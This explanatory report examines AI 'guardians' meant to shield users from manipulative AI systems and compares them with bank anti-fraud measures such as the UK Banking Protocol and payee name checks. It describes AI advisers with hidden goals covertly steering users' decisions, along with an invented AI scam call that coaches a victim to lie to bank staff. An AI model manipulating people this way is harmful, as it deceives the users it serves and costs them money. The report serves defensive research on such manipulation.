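# AI guardians that protect a user from manipulation by other AI systems

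## What a guardian is and what it has to do

An AI guardian is an AI system that works for one person. It watches that person's dealings with other AI systems, and with callers who may be using AI, and steps in when it detects manipulation. Several research groups tried guardians in chat windows in 2026. Banks have worked for longer on a related problem, in which a fraudster talks a customer into sending money.

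In an invented case, Ellen gets a call from what sounds like her bank's fraud team but is an AI system. It reads out her last two card purchases and tells her that someone inside her branch is emptying accounts. It says her £8,000 in savings will be fine if she moves it now to a "safe account". It adds that the name check in her banking app may fail because the account is new, and tells her to say the money is for a kitchen if anyone at the bank asks. Ellen opens the app to make the payment herself. She wants to send the money, and nobody has stolen her password or is threatening her.

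The voice is a manipulator, meaning an AI system, or a person using one, that tries to steer someone towards a goal it hides. Calls like this from human criminals are common. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, puts losses to criminals posing as a bank or the police at £55.5 million for 2025. In its advice to customers, UK Finance (2026) warns that such criminals spend hours researching a target. An AI system could research and call a great many people at once.

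### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, sort influence by how it works on the person. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents the facts, in ways likely to impair the person's decision-making. Deception, which plants a false belief, is one kind of manipulation. Coercion works through "irresistible incentives", such as an imminent threat of violence.

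On this view, Ellen's caller is manipulating her, however politely it speaks. It tells her to move the money because a thief can reach the account, which might be a good reason if it were true.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built a guardian called DISARM. Their paper, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see. The two definitions agree about Ellen's call but differ on open pressure. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out, people commonly count nagging and guilt trips as manipulation, though both are hard to miss.

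A more practical difficulty is that a guardian mostly has only words to go on. Suppose a car salesman tells a customer that this is the last car at the price and that two other people are coming to see it this afternoon. He has given her relevant facts if those two people exist and is manipulating her if he made them up, but the transcript is the same either way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Claudia Mills holds that a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones and knows that they are bad. A guardian can't determine from a transcript what the salesman knows. Other philosophers, such as Jason Hanna, ask whether the reasons are bad, whatever the speaker believes. That test is easier for a guardian to apply, because it can at least look up a price or an account number.

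Now suppose Ellen's son hears about the call and rings her in a panic. He tells her that she will lose everything, that she will never forgive herself, and that she has to hang up this minute. He is using her fear to get her to act before she has thought it over. A detector that looked only for emotional pressure would flag him and might miss a calm fraudster. Whose interests the speaker serves matters here at least as much as the tactics. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of thirty experts, gives the example of an AI agent that nudges a person to stand up. The nudge is help if the person's vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be manipulation if the agent issues it mainly to satisfy an insurer's rules on behaviour.

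El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", since a fitness coach may cite good evidence about exercise and shame the client about their body in the same session. *An Elusive Concept* (2025), the opening chapter of a Cambridge University Press book on manipulation, raises the suspicion that no definition will capture manipulation.

People can still agree on many cases of manipulation. For *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026), researchers scripted when a chatbot would flatter the user, favour a brand or try one of three other tactics. Two of the researchers separately labelled 150 of the chatbot's messages, using a shared codebook and without seeing the script. They agreed on whether a message was manipulative 90.7% of the time, and both identified the same 40 of the 51 messages that the script had marked for manipulation. Agreement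 between strangers about ordinary conversation is probably lower, because these two researchers were looking for five tactics they had defined in advance. Nobody should expect a guardian to be right about cases on which careful people disagree.

Ellen's call is easier than that because so much of it can be checked, including whether her bank rang her and whether the account belongs to the bank. An instruction to lie to bank staff is suspicious whatever the caller's tone.

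### Four steps that can each fail

To save the £8,000, a guardian would have to see the exchange, recognise the manipulation, reach Ellen in time and change what she does. Each step depends on the one before, so the probabilities multiply. A guardian that succeeded at each step nine times in ten would protect her about two times in three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66). At eight times in ten, the figure drops to about two in five. These rates are made up, but they show why a detector's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how safe a user is.

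A guardian has to be able to see the exchange between the user and the manipulator. Ellen's bank can see her payment but not the phone call, and software that listens to the call on her phone may not be able to see the payment. A guardian built into one chat window can't follow the conversation if the manipulator suggests continuing in another app. The research prototypes avoid this problem by working inside a single conversation. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) has the simplest design. A second language model, the "warden", reads every message between the user and an AI adviser, but not the adviser's private reasoning.

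**Recognising manipulation.** A guardian can raise a false alarm by intervening in an honest interaction, or miss manipulation by failing to intervene. Honest advice can be hard to tell from manipulation. When honest AI advisers talked a user through the trade-offs between two job candidates, the warden too often mistook the discussion for steering. How much such errors matter depends on the base rate, which is the share of all interactions that are manipulative. When the base rate is very low, even a detector that seldom errs can have poor precision, which is the share of its alarms that are correct.

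**Reaching the user in time.** Fraudsters deliberately give their victims little time. *Authorised Push Payment Scams*, a customer page from the British bank First Direct, describes how criminals hurry people and make them panic before they have had time to think. A warning also has to get noticed. In an early trial of DISARM with twelve people, participants hardly used a side panel listing every tactic so far, because reading it took effort and the conversation was moving on. Short labels directly under the chatbot's messages worked much better, so Smith and colleagues kept the labels and dropped the panel. Their design puts one compulsory notice into the chat and lets users open detailed explanations if they want them. However, Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite brain-imaging evidence that people tend to disregard a warning that interrupts them while they are busy with something else, as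 Ellen is when a voice she trusts is telling her what to tap.

**Changing what the user does.** Ellen may read the warning, understand it and pay anyway. Going ahead despite the guardian's intervention is called an override, and her caller has already prepared her for it by telling her that the name check may fail. UK Finance observes that in investment scams, people who believe the payee is genuine are likely to pay regardless of warnings. Smith and colleagues also note that a correction is useful to someone who has read a false claim, but learning that an AI system is manipulating them does not show people how to respond. Poonsiriwong and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which shoppers correctly identified that an assistant was steering them and still often chose the product it was pushing. Their own results suggest that a warning can also change people's choices without making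 them better at identifying manipulation.

### What it may read, what it may do and who runs it

Reading more helps a guardian see and recognise manipulation, but it reduces the user's privacy. To catch Ellen's caller, a guardian would have had to listen to her calls, including the ones with her doctor. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of participants rated their chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Their own guardian, an animated dog called AI Watchdog that barks when it detects a manipulative message, reads only the text of the chat. They also chose a classifier whose weights anyone can download, so that a later version could run on the user's own device, but the prototype sent each exchange to a server that the researchers ran. Jenkins and colleagues raise a similar concern about security agents in the home. They note that someone must oversee the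 agent, and that other people with access to the data may use it for new purposes.

The mildest option for a guardian is to advise the user. The warden sends the user notes that the adviser never sees, and it cannot block anything. AI Watchdog names the suspected tactic, asks the user to reflect, and leaves the chatbot's message unchanged. Both groups of researchers stop there because they think the decision should stay with the user. A stronger guardian could add friction, meaning an extra step or a wait that gives the user time to reconsider. It could bring in a third person, as British bank staff do when they call the police about a customer who seems to be being defrauded. Or it could block the action.

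The more forcefully a guardian can intervene, the more accurate it needs to be. An unnecessary note wastes a few seconds and some patience, but an unnecessary block could make Ellen lose a house she is trying to buy, and if it happened twice she would look for a way to switch the guardian off. Advice is therefore the natural choice for a guardian that is often wrong, but it gives the least protection to someone in Ellen's position, who already has an explanation for every warning.

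A guardian also needs an operator, which could be the user, an independent firm, a phone maker, a bank, or the company whose chatbot the guardian is watching. Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue that the operator should be separate from the chatbot's maker, because a third party can assess a conversation without sharing the maker's incentives. A separate operator can still have other conflicts of interest. For example, a bank that repays fraud victims has its own money at stake.

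Guardians of this kind are easily confused with "guardian agents", which companies can already buy. *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI*, from the business research firm Gartner, uses that term for AI systems that monitor an organisation's other AI systems. Gartner forecasts that they will start with quality control, then observe whether AI systems do what their designers intended, and eventually shut down rogue agents. The organisation is the customer, and its guardian agents check other systems against its own intentions. If a shop sets up its sales agent to push customers towards an overpriced warranty, a guardian agent in Gartner's sense might find nothing wrong, because the sales agent is working as designed, whereas a guardian acting for the shopper ought to object.

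Jenkins and colleagues list four problems of influence: people using AI agents to manipulate other people, agents steering their own users, attackers hijacking agents through planted instructions, and advertisers or platforms shaping an agent's behaviour through contracts and default settings. A company has good reason to guard against hijacking, but much less reason to guard its customers against default settings that it chose itself.

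### How far fraud is a fair comparison

Ellen's call was an authorised push payment (APP) scam, in which the criminal tricks the victim into sending the payment themselves. British banks and regulators have tracked these scams for years. *What are Authorised Push Payment scams?*, from the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), mentions only fraudsters who pose as a genuine payee. The regulator's formal definition, in a direction by the PSR (2023), also covers payments whose purpose is fraudulent although the payer believes it is legitimate. UK Finance's definition includes "dishonest manipulation to persuade victims", which is very nearly the subject of the AI research. Its members counted 248,070 cases in 2025, with losses of £576.4 million, up 19% in a year. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) gives losses of £316 million for the first half of 2026, 22% more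 than a year before.

A bank trying to stop authorised push payment (APP) scams has a task much like a guardian's. In an unauthorised fraud, a thief gets into the account, and stronger security helps. In an APP scam, the account holder makes the payment herself, so passwords and fingerprint checks only confirm her identity. The bank can step in between her decision and the loss, but it has very little time, because more than 90% of APP scams go through Faster Payments, a UK system that usually moves money within seconds. Like a guardian, the bank also has to pick out the few deceived customers from the many making legitimate payments.

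Fraud also has the advantage that its losses are recorded. The three chat experiments of 2026 (the warden, AI Watchdog and DISARM) had 758 participants in total, and none of them had savings at risk. Manipulation worked often enough in those experiments to be a concern; without a warden, an AI adviser with a hidden goal achieved it in about two thirds of decisions. But the experiments don't show how frightened people respond to a warning when real money is at stake.

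The comparison is weakest where there is no payment. A payment leaves a record, and an intervention just before it can still prevent the harm. Many conversations offer no such record or moment to intervene. If a companion chatbot spends six months making its user a little more suspicious of her sister, there is no single message for the guardian to block. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that long exchanges allow influence in small and sometimes unnoticeable steps, and Jenkins and colleagues think that slight, persistent influence may be more dangerous than an overt attack. The guardian's performance is also harder to measure. A fraud victim usually discovers that the money has gone, but someone whom a chatbot has talked into a worse hotel may never know, so the guardian's failure goes unrecorded.

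Many frauds are more drawn out than Ellen's one phone call. UK Finance separates scams in which the criminal diverts money meant for a real payee from scams in which the victim pays the intended person, but for a purpose that turns out to be false. Ellen's case is a diversion, where checking the payee's name may help. But diversions now make up just under a quarter of APP losses, down from more than half in 2020. The other kind, which includes investment and romance scams, cost £437 million in 2025. A romance scam involves 9.7 payments on average, often small ones at first, and victims of romance or investment scams can take years to realise what has happened. These slow frauds are probably the better guide to a manipulative chatbot, and UK Finance finds them harder to stop with the tools banks have.

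The comparison underrates guardians in one respect, because a guardian on the call would hear the voice tell Ellen to lie about a kitchen, while her bank has to judge from an amount, an account number and her past habits.

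## Bank staff who question customers and call the police

When a customer pays at a branch counter, the teller can ask what the money is for and watch the customer answer, so the bank has more to judge by than an amount and an account number. In 2016, British banks built a national scheme on this, the Banking Protocol. Under it, branch staff who suspect a scam call the police while the customer is still in the building.

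### From the counter to the police officer

UK Finance set up the scheme with local police forces and National Trading Standards, a consumer-protection body. London's Metropolitan Police ran the first trial in October 2016, and every UK force has taken part since March 2018, according to UK Finance's *£32 million of fraud stopped by finance industry and police* (2021). The scheme originally had a narrow target, which Action Fraud, a British police service for reporting fraud, describes as scams in which criminals trick people into going to their bank, withdrawing money and handing it over.

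Branch staff first learn the warning signs. Surrey Police list three: the customer seems to be under pressure, a criminal seems to be coaching them, or they are about to withdraw money for a scam. Staff then talk to the customer, using what Surrey Police call "compassionate questioning". In the cases that the banks have published, staff mostly uncovered the scam by asking plainly what the money was for and who had asked for it. A woman in her 80s wanted £1,500 in cash because builders, who said they were working on her neighbour's roof, had told her that hers needed urgent repairs. Her explanation worried the staff. Another woman in her 80s wanted £2,000 because a man from "her bank" had told her to withdraw it, go home and ring him for further instructions. The staff could tell her immediately that the man was not from the bank.

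If staff are still concerned after hearing the customer's answers, they can refuse the transaction and make an emergency call. The police treat the call as a priority, and officers come to the branch, talk to the customer and arrest any suspect who is still nearby. In April 2025, two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 for guttering returned to their branch because the company wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them in a van and were waiting outside. A member of staff made the call, and officers stopped the van and arrested both men in it on suspicion of fraud, UK Finance reports. After this kind of call, the bank may put extra checks on the customer's future payments, and the customer may get fraud advice or a referral to social services.

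The banks and police extended the scheme to telephone and online payments because checks at the counter miss people who bank from home. According to UK Finance, staff who suspect a scam first ask the customer to come into a branch, where colleagues can question them in person. If the customer can't come, for example because of a disability, staff alert the police, who visit the home and assess whether a fraud is under way. In an early case, telephone banking staff reported a payment and saved a customer from losing £165,000 to a romance fraudster. By September 2021, 36 of the 45 police forces had signed up to the extension.

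Some published cases combine both routes. In one, the bank blocked a woman's online payment of £2,500 to a friend in the United States, who had supposedly asked over social media for help with hospital fees. She went to her branch to sort it out, and the staff called the police. So the bank's payment controls can be fairly crude if a person follows up on the payments they block.

The police also pass information to banks. Surrey and Sussex police helped develop a process in which officers notify a person's bank if they find that the person is vulnerable to fraud, perhaps because of illness or cognitive impairment. The bank can then monitor the account more closely. Banks and other payment firms received 741 such notifications in 2025, compared with the 12,034 emergency calls from banks to the police.

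### What £4,886 a call means

Credit Connect's *£55m of fraud prevented by rapid response scheme* (2023) reports 11,643 calls and £55.5 million of fraud prevented in 2022, or £4,767 a call. The latest annual figures, for 2025, come to £4,886 a call. Both averages are about a fifth below the £6,077 a call that Action Fraud reported for the scheme's early years, before adjusting for inflation.

| Period | Calls to police | Sum stopped | Sum per call | Arrests | Source |
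| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch to the first £100m | 16,462 | £100m | £6,077 | 664 | Action Fraud |
| January to June 2021 | 4,782 | £32m | £6,672 | over 90 | UK Finance |
| 2022 | 11,643 | £55.5m | £4,767 | 197 | Credit Connect |
| 2025 | 12,034 | £58.8m | £4,886 | 136 | UK Finance |
| Launch to end of 2022 | 45,488 | £258.2m | £5,676 | 1,202 | Credit Connect |
| Launch to end of 2025 | over 81,000 | £433m | about £5,300 | 1,662 | UK Finance |

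Arrests per call have fallen much faster than the sum per call, from about one arrest for every 25 calls in the early years to one for every 88 in 2025. The extension to phone and online banking probably explains part of this, since there is no criminal nearby to arrest when a customer pays from home. But staff may also be calling on weaker suspicions, and the published totals don't show how much each change contributed.

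It's also hard to say how much money the scheme has saved, because there is no similar set of branches without the protocol to compare against. The "prevented" sum counts every stopped payment as money saved, but some customers would have changed their minds anyway, alone or after calling a relative, and others may have paid the criminal later some other way. The sum may also be too low in some cases. The roofers had already come back once for more money and might well have done so again, in which case stopping the £15,000 payment saved the couple more than £15,000.

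UK Finance publishes figures for calls, arrests and money, but not the number of calls about customers whose payments turned out to be genuine. Without that number, nobody outside the scheme can work out its precision, meaning the share of calls that involved real fraud. A call that made a customer miss an appointment while police asked about a genuine payment for a kitchen would be counted in the 12,034 like any other.

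The scheme also clearly fails to reach most victims. In 2025, staff called the police roughly once for every twenty APP scams that succeeded, though the comparison is loose because the calls also cover cash withdrawals.

### Trained tellers and untrained ones

Better evidence on questioning by staff comes from the United States. AARP, an organisation for people over 50, developed an online course called BankSafe that teaches bank and credit union staff to stop financial exploitation before the money leaves. The Center for Gerontology at Virginia Tech, a university, evaluated the course in a six-month pilot. According to Virginia Tech's *AARP BankSafe Research Report*, the pilot covered 500 branches of 82 institutions in 11 states. AARP counted 1,816 participating employees, some of whom took the course while others served as a control group.

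Bank staff who took BankSafe training saved customers $900,915, or $865 per employee, while untrained staff saved $54,384, or $70 per employee, according to AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training* (2019). The trained staff also reported more than four times as many suspected incidents of financial exploitation.

A single customer may account for much of these differences. Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works* lists among the pilot's results one person who avoided losing $500,000. If the trained group's total includes that money, as it appears to, that one case makes up more than half of it. Without it, the trained staff saved about $385 each, which is still over five times the figure for the untrained staff but well below twelve times.

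AARP and Virginia Tech describe a control group but not random assignment, so keener branches may have been more likely to take the course. AARP's director of BankSafe also co-wrote the evaluation. As in Britain, money counts as "saved" on the assumption that the customer would otherwise have lost it. The pilot is decent evidence that training makes staff notice and act more often, but weaker evidence of how much money that saves. AARP's published results don't include how often trained staff held up honest payments.

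### US laws that let firms call someone or wait

A much larger body of evidence concerns financial advisers and brokers. US law already required financial institutions to report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, but reporting did little to limit losses because the money was often hard to recover. In 2016 the association of state securities regulators adopted a model law that gives firms two new powers. A firm that suspects exploitation of an older client may call a "trusted contact" the client has named in advance. It may also delay a payment from the account for 15 to 25 days while it investigates. The law doesn't require firms to use either power or reward them for doing so.

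Thirty states had adopted such laws by the end of 2020, at different times. In *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse*, Carlin, Umar and Yi (2022) used these differences in timing to estimate the laws' effect. They compared the change in reports of abuse after a state adopted a law with the change over the same months in states without one. The difference is a fair estimate of the law's effect if reports in both groups followed the same trend before adoption, which they checked. The data cover 3,139 counties, month by month, from 2014 to 2020.

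An average county had 1.3 reports of suspected elder exploitation a month. After adoption, reports fell by 9% of that average in the first year and by 23% in the second. The larger fall in the second year makes sense, because firms needed time to train staff and ask clients for a trusted contact. Reports fell more in counties with more advisers and brokers per person, and in places where older people were more socially isolated.

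The law could have reduced reports without reducing abuse, because an adviser who calls a client's niece and learns that an odd payment is a wedding present has no reason to file a report. Carlin and colleagues therefore looked at crimes recorded by the police in which the victim had lost money. They compared victims over 65 with victims aged 50 to 64 in the same state and month. Crimes against the older group fell by 3.9% in the first year and 7.2% in the second, and the drop was bigger for larger losses.

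These smaller numbers are probably the better guide to harm avoided. Rice Business' *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse*, a summary from the university where two of the authors work, says the law cut abuse by 15%, but that figure matches the fall in reports. The estimate has also changed between drafts. An earlier draft, *Deputization* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2020), put the decrease in suspected cases at 4% to 6%.

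Firms seem to have called clients' trusted contacts far more often than they placed holds on transactions. The head of Alabama's securities division told researchers that reaching a trusted contact resolves nine cases in ten, and that a hold is the last resort. Some of the effect may come from deterrence, since a nephew who learns that his aunt's adviser can call her friends may decide not to exploit her. The researchers found no increase in regulatory action against advisers, which suggests that few of them abused the new powers. But regulatory action would be a poor measure of honest mistakes, because a client who waited three weeks for her own money might not have reported it.

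The study provides little evidence about scams by strangers on the phone. The fall occurred in reports from banks and securities firms, which mostly concern theft by relatives and caregivers. Reports from money-transfer businesses, which mostly concern overseas scams, didn't fall. But those businesses employ few of the advisers and brokers covered by the law, so this doesn't show that calls and holds fail against strangers. The evidence on BankSafe has the same limitation, since AARP reports that a family member was the culprit in 70% of the cases staff halted. Calling the trusted contact is therefore sometimes risky, because that person may be the thief, and the US laws allow firms not to call.

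### Japanese counts of scams that someone stopped

Unlike UK Finance, Japanese police forces publish the number of frauds stopped at the last moment alongside the number that succeeded. Their main category, "special fraud", covers scams in which criminals win a victim's trust by phone or other remote means and get the victim to send or hand over money. Police encourage bank and shop staff to speak up when a customer seems to be caught in one. In Saitama, north of Tokyo, officers have given boards to convenience stores for staff to use when approaching a likely victim, according to Saitama Prefectural Police's *特殊詐欺の現状と対策*.

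More of these frauds were stopped in 2025 in Hyogo, the prefecture around Kobe, than in any other prefecture. Hyogo Prefectural Police's *令和７年中における特殊詐欺等の情勢について* lists 2,156 frauds that relatives and others prevented by speaking up, and 1,967 recorded cases. The prevented frauds were about 52% of the combined total. That isn't a success rate for bank staff, because it includes frauds stopped by families, and Hyogo isn't typical, because it ranked first.

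The decline in Hyogo is more worrying than the current figure. The same calculation for the previous year gives about 62%. In 2025, recorded cases rose by 522 and prevented cases fell by 166. The police also report a sharp rise in losses through internet banking, which made up 43% of the money lost, and a larger share of victims of working age. Payments seem to be moving to places where no one is standing next to the victim, though the police don't draw that link.

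The results are even worse for slower scams. Shimane Prefecture's *令和６年中のＳＮＳ型投資・ロマンス詐欺発生状況について* covers investment and romance scams on social media in 2024, in a rural prefecture in western Japan. Banks, shops and others stopped 18 of 79 cases, or 22.8%. They saved ¥11.75 million, while victims lost ¥579.5 million, so only 2% of the total was saved. Part of the gap between these sums may arise because a teller stops one payment, while a loss can include many. With only 79 cases, a handful of big losses could also shift the percentage a lot. But the result fits the British experience that drawn-out scams are harder to stop.

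None of this has reversed the national trend. *Fake Police Scams Double in Japan as Financial Losses from Fraud Soar*, on Nippon.com, reports 27,832 cases of special fraud in 2025 and record losses of ¥142.3 billion, almost twice the previous year's total.

### What a teller has that software may lack

A fraudster who has kept someone frightened on the phone for an hour loses some control over them during the time it takes them to get to a branch. At the counter, the customer's attention shifts from the caller to the teller. A fraud victim in Sussex recalled that a woman at her building society had advised her to unplug the landline for a few minutes after a suspicious call so that the caller couldn't stay on the line.

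A teller can also see signs that a transcript leaves out, such as shaking hands or a stranger hovering by the door. Lord Toby Harris, who chaired National Trading Standards, told Action Fraud that its investigators often see vulnerable people "frogmarched" into banks to withdraw cash. Software on a phone could perhaps detect distress in a voice, but it would not have seen the roofers' van.

Bank staff can also base each question on the customer's last answer. An automated payment warning usually offers a few fixed choices, and a scammer can tell the customer in advance which to pick. If she says she is paying for a new kitchen, a teller can ask which company is fitting it and when they came to measure. This advantage is probably shrinking, since a language model can ask follow-up questions too. But a model can't easily match the authority of a teller or police officer. If a scammer claimed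 to be calling from the bank, a teller can say on the bank's behalf that it didn't make the call, and a uniformed officer is good evidence against a story about a secret police operation.

Outside help seems to matter. AARP, citing two studies from 2019, says that intended victims avoid losing money more than half the time when a third party steps in. This doesn't prove that the intervention prevented the loss, because people whom a bystander can reach may be easier to persuade. AARP also reports that only one in four people buying gift cards for a scammer got a warning from shop staff.

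An AI guardian could copy part of this approach by calling a relative or the bank, but it could not rely on the police in the same way. Tellers across the UK make about 33 emergency calls a day, each after a trained person has spoken to the customer. If ten million people had a guardian on their phones and each guardian called the police by mistake once in ten years, that would add about 2,700 calls a day.

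### Customers who have a story ready

Criminals know that staff will ask questions, so they often tell victims to give a false story, as Ellen's caller did with the kitchen. Surrey Police therefore lists coaching as a warning sign. Some criminals also cut the victim off from anyone who might object. Nagano Prefectural Police's *令和７年７月末の電話でお金詐欺(特殊詐欺)等発生傾向* (2025) describes fake officers who tell victims they are bound to secrecy so that they won't consult anyone. Some order the victim to stay in a hotel and report in every two hours.

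A teller's questions are less useful when the customer lies. A customer who falsely says she is paying for a kitchen believes that she is protecting her savings or helping the police, and she may lie quite well. Staff will miss her if they accept every plausible answer, but if they are stricter, they will doubt many people who really are buying kitchens. A guardian that had heard the scammer's call would not depend on her account, but it would still have to persuade her. Some customers insist on paying even after staff have explained the fraud.

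The caller may also have already turned the victim against the staff. Surrey Police describe a woman who handed over £5,000 in cash and euros to fraudsters posing as Metropolitan Police officers. They had told her they were investigating counterfeit money inside her branch, so she thought the staff, who were best placed to stop her, were suspects. Lloyds later refunded the money.

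## Checking the name of the person being paid

British banks run a check called Confirmation of Payee before most transfers, comparing the name Ellen types with the name on the receiving account. Lying to a teller about a kitchen would not affect the result. According to the Payment Systems Regulator, over 320 organisations offer the check, covering more than 99% of Faster Payments and completing over two million checks a day.

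### Ellen's payment under each answer

Ellen enters a name, a sort code and an account number in her banking app. Her bank sends them to the bank that holds the account, which compares the name with its own records. As UK Finance explains, one of four answers then comes back, before any money moves:

- **Match:** the name is right, and the payer can go ahead.
- **Close match:** the name is similar, so the app shows the account holder's actual name for the payer to check.
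- **No match:** the name is wrong, and the app advises the payer to contact whoever they are trying to pay.
- **Unavailable:** the check didn't work, perhaps because the request timed out.

Suppose an accomplice of Ellen's caller opened the "safe account" in his own name. If Ellen types her bank's name or her own, the result is "no match". The check is most likely to save her £8,000 in this case, because the result contradicts the caller's story. But the caller has already given her an innocent explanation for a failed check, and she can still send the money.

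Real victims have heard similar explanations. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British customers and their banks, describes one case in its decision *DRN-5593476*. A fraudster told a Ms H that an account at Cashplus was partly in her name, so she named herself as the payee and sent over £5,000. Cashplus credited the money although the account wasn't hers. At the time, it had no duty to check the name on an incoming payment against the account holder's.

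A "close match" would show Ellen the real account name, which helps if the name looks wrong to her, but criminals can choose a name that looks plausible. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5033676*, a scammer set up accounts whose names were "remarkably similar" to the name of the customer's own account. The ombudsman didn't expect a customer in a panic to find that odd.

The caller can also get a "match" by telling Ellen the true name on the account and giving her a reason for it. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6232247* describes a company director, Miss B, who got a call in September 2024 from someone posing as her bank. The caller had her send £20,000, £800 and £3,450 to a third party's HSBC account within fourteen minutes. He said the unfamiliar name was temporary, to hide the funds, and the bank would change it back later. Miss B typed that name as the recipient, so a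 name check would have found nothing wrong.

The correct name also made the payments look ordinary to HSBC, because they appeared to be meant for the account holder. This was one of the ombudsman's reasons for deciding that HSBC had no grounds to conclude that someone was misusing the account.

If the check is unavailable, Ellen learns nothing about the account. This was more of a problem when many firms hadn't joined the scheme. LBC's *Some people ‘ignoring crucial name-check warnings when making bank transfers’* (2022) reports a survey of more than 2,000 people for Lloyds Bank, in which only 47% said they would make further checks if they saw that the name check was unavailable. About 8% said they had gone ahead with a transfer even though the name and number didn't exactly match.

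A failed name check doesn't necessarily prompt anyone other than the payer to act. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5661299*, a small business complained that NatWest should have noticed when a payment failed the check, but the ombudsman disagreed because the flag is meant to alert the person paying. The check therefore relies on the person the criminal has deceived to interpret the result correctly.

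### Wrong accounts and false stories

Name checks work well against mistyped account numbers and against invoice fraud, in which a criminal sends a bill in a real company's name with his own account number on it. The name on the account then differs from the company's name. Often the criminal isn't on the phone to explain the difference away, and the payer can call the company.

*Banks hit major milestones as scam-fighting technology stops thousands of risky transfers* (Australian Payments Plus, 2026) describes a customer of a bank in Newcastle, Australia, who nearly lost $6,000 to a business that looked legitimate. The name check showed that the account details the business had supplied didn't match the receiving bank's records. The mismatch prompted a pause, but settling the matter took a conversation with branch staff and the two checks they suggested, of the company's business number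 and its insurance. The customer came back the next day to say it was a scam.

A name check can't detect a scam in which the payee gives their real name. If a man sells a car that doesn't exist and gives his own name, the check correctly returns "match". Payment Expert (2026) calls these "malicious payee" scams, which name checks were never designed to catch. They cause most British APP losses.

In Britain, losses from invoice scams, impersonation scams and fraud by people posing as a company's chief executive fell to record lows in 2025, while losses from purchase, investment and romance scams reached record highs, UK Finance reports. This is what one would expect if name checks work against diversions to a wrong account and little else. But UK Finance attributes the falls to investment in fraud prevention and to customer education in general, and the totals don't isolate the effect of name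 checks from that of banks' other measures.

### Two popular figures for how much fraud it prevents

People who promote name checks often cite a 17% fall in British APP fraud. Bish and Nounou (2024), in *Confirmation of Payee*, present it as a promising result of the scheme and date it to 2023. Both work for Bottomline, which sells fraud-prevention products to go with the check. They seem to have the wrong year. According to UK Finance, losses fell by 17% in 2022, to £485.2 million, but by only 5% in 2023, to £459.7 million. The number of cases rose by 12% in 2023, according to Vixio, a news service on financial regulation.

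The 2022 fall isn't good evidence for the check either. Investment fraud made up 24% of that year's losses and had dropped by 34%. If the 34% refers to losses, as it appears to, investment fraud losses fell by about £60 million, out of a total fall of about £99 million. Most victims of investment fraud pay the account they mean to pay. A name check can catch a criminal posing as a real investment firm, but it is unlikely to explain most of the drop in investment fraud.

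A narrower figure is more encouraging. Cases in which criminals impersonated a bank or the police fell by 37% in 2023. A name check ought to help prevent these cases, and around then the check was spreading to smaller firms, having started with the largest banking groups in 2020. But UK Finance credited consumer education for the fall, and the figures don't show which explanation is right.

Firms joined at different times, so a researcher could estimate the effect as Carlin and colleagues did for US state laws, by comparing diversions into accounts at firms that had joined with those at firms that hadn't yet. Lloyds made a crude version of this comparison in 2022 and found that payments involving firms outside the scheme were up to 100 times more likely to be reported later as fraud. But the bank warned that those firms also differed in how much they invested in preventing fraud. Frontier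 Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026) didn't evaluate Confirmation of Payee, so it doesn't provide this estimate.

The other popular figure is an 81% reduction in fraud in the Netherlands, where banks began checking names against account numbers in 2017. Bish and Nounou apply it to "foreign domestic transfers", an unclear phrase. The figure seems to come from SurePay, the company that sells the Dutch check. SurePay's chief executive, David-Jan Janse, said in PYMNTS's *SurePay, SEPAmail.eu and StreamMind Target Cross-Border Payments Fraud* that its customers had seen an 81% drop in reported scams and a 67% drop in misdirected payments since 2017.

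Later sources make a broader claim. BEUC's *Faster and safer payments*, from a European consumer lobby that campaigned for an EU-wide check, gives "up to 81%" of fraud cases. Signicat, which resells SurePay's product, applies the 81% to "bank and identity fraud". By 2026, RegTech Analyst's *Verification of Payee* described it as a cut in "all-cause fraud" and repeated the 67% figure for misdirected payments. A check on account names could hardly have cut all fraud by four fifths, since it doesn't prevent fraud with stolen cards.

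SurePay began as a start-up inside Rabobank, a large Dutch bank. An earlier announcement, Finextra's *Rabobank and Friss unlock the value of Iban-Name Check for insurers*, makes the more modest claim that invoice fraud at Rabobank fell by 70% and incorrect transfers halved after the bank introduced the check. The fraud figure is also a before-and-after comparison from an interested party, but the check targets this type of fraud, so a large effect is believable.

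Some of the fraud probably moved to payments that the check didn't cover. *IBAN-name check*, by PwC's consulting arm Strategy&, describes a Dutch bank that saw much less domestic invoice fraud and a shift of fraud towards cross-border payments. At that time, a criminal could avoid a national check by using a foreign account.

### How often the answer is "no match"

An EU regulation has since closed much of that gap. Since 9 October 2025, banks and other payment firms in the euro area have had to offer a similar check, Verification of Payee, on ordinary and instant transfers in euros. By April 2026, 2,768 firms had joined the common scheme, all but 25 of them in the euro area, according to the European Payments Council's *EPC Update on Payment Schemes and VOP* (2026). Firms in EU countries outside the euro area have until July 2027 to offer the check. The payer can still make the transfer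 whatever the result, according to the Banque centrale du Luxembourg.

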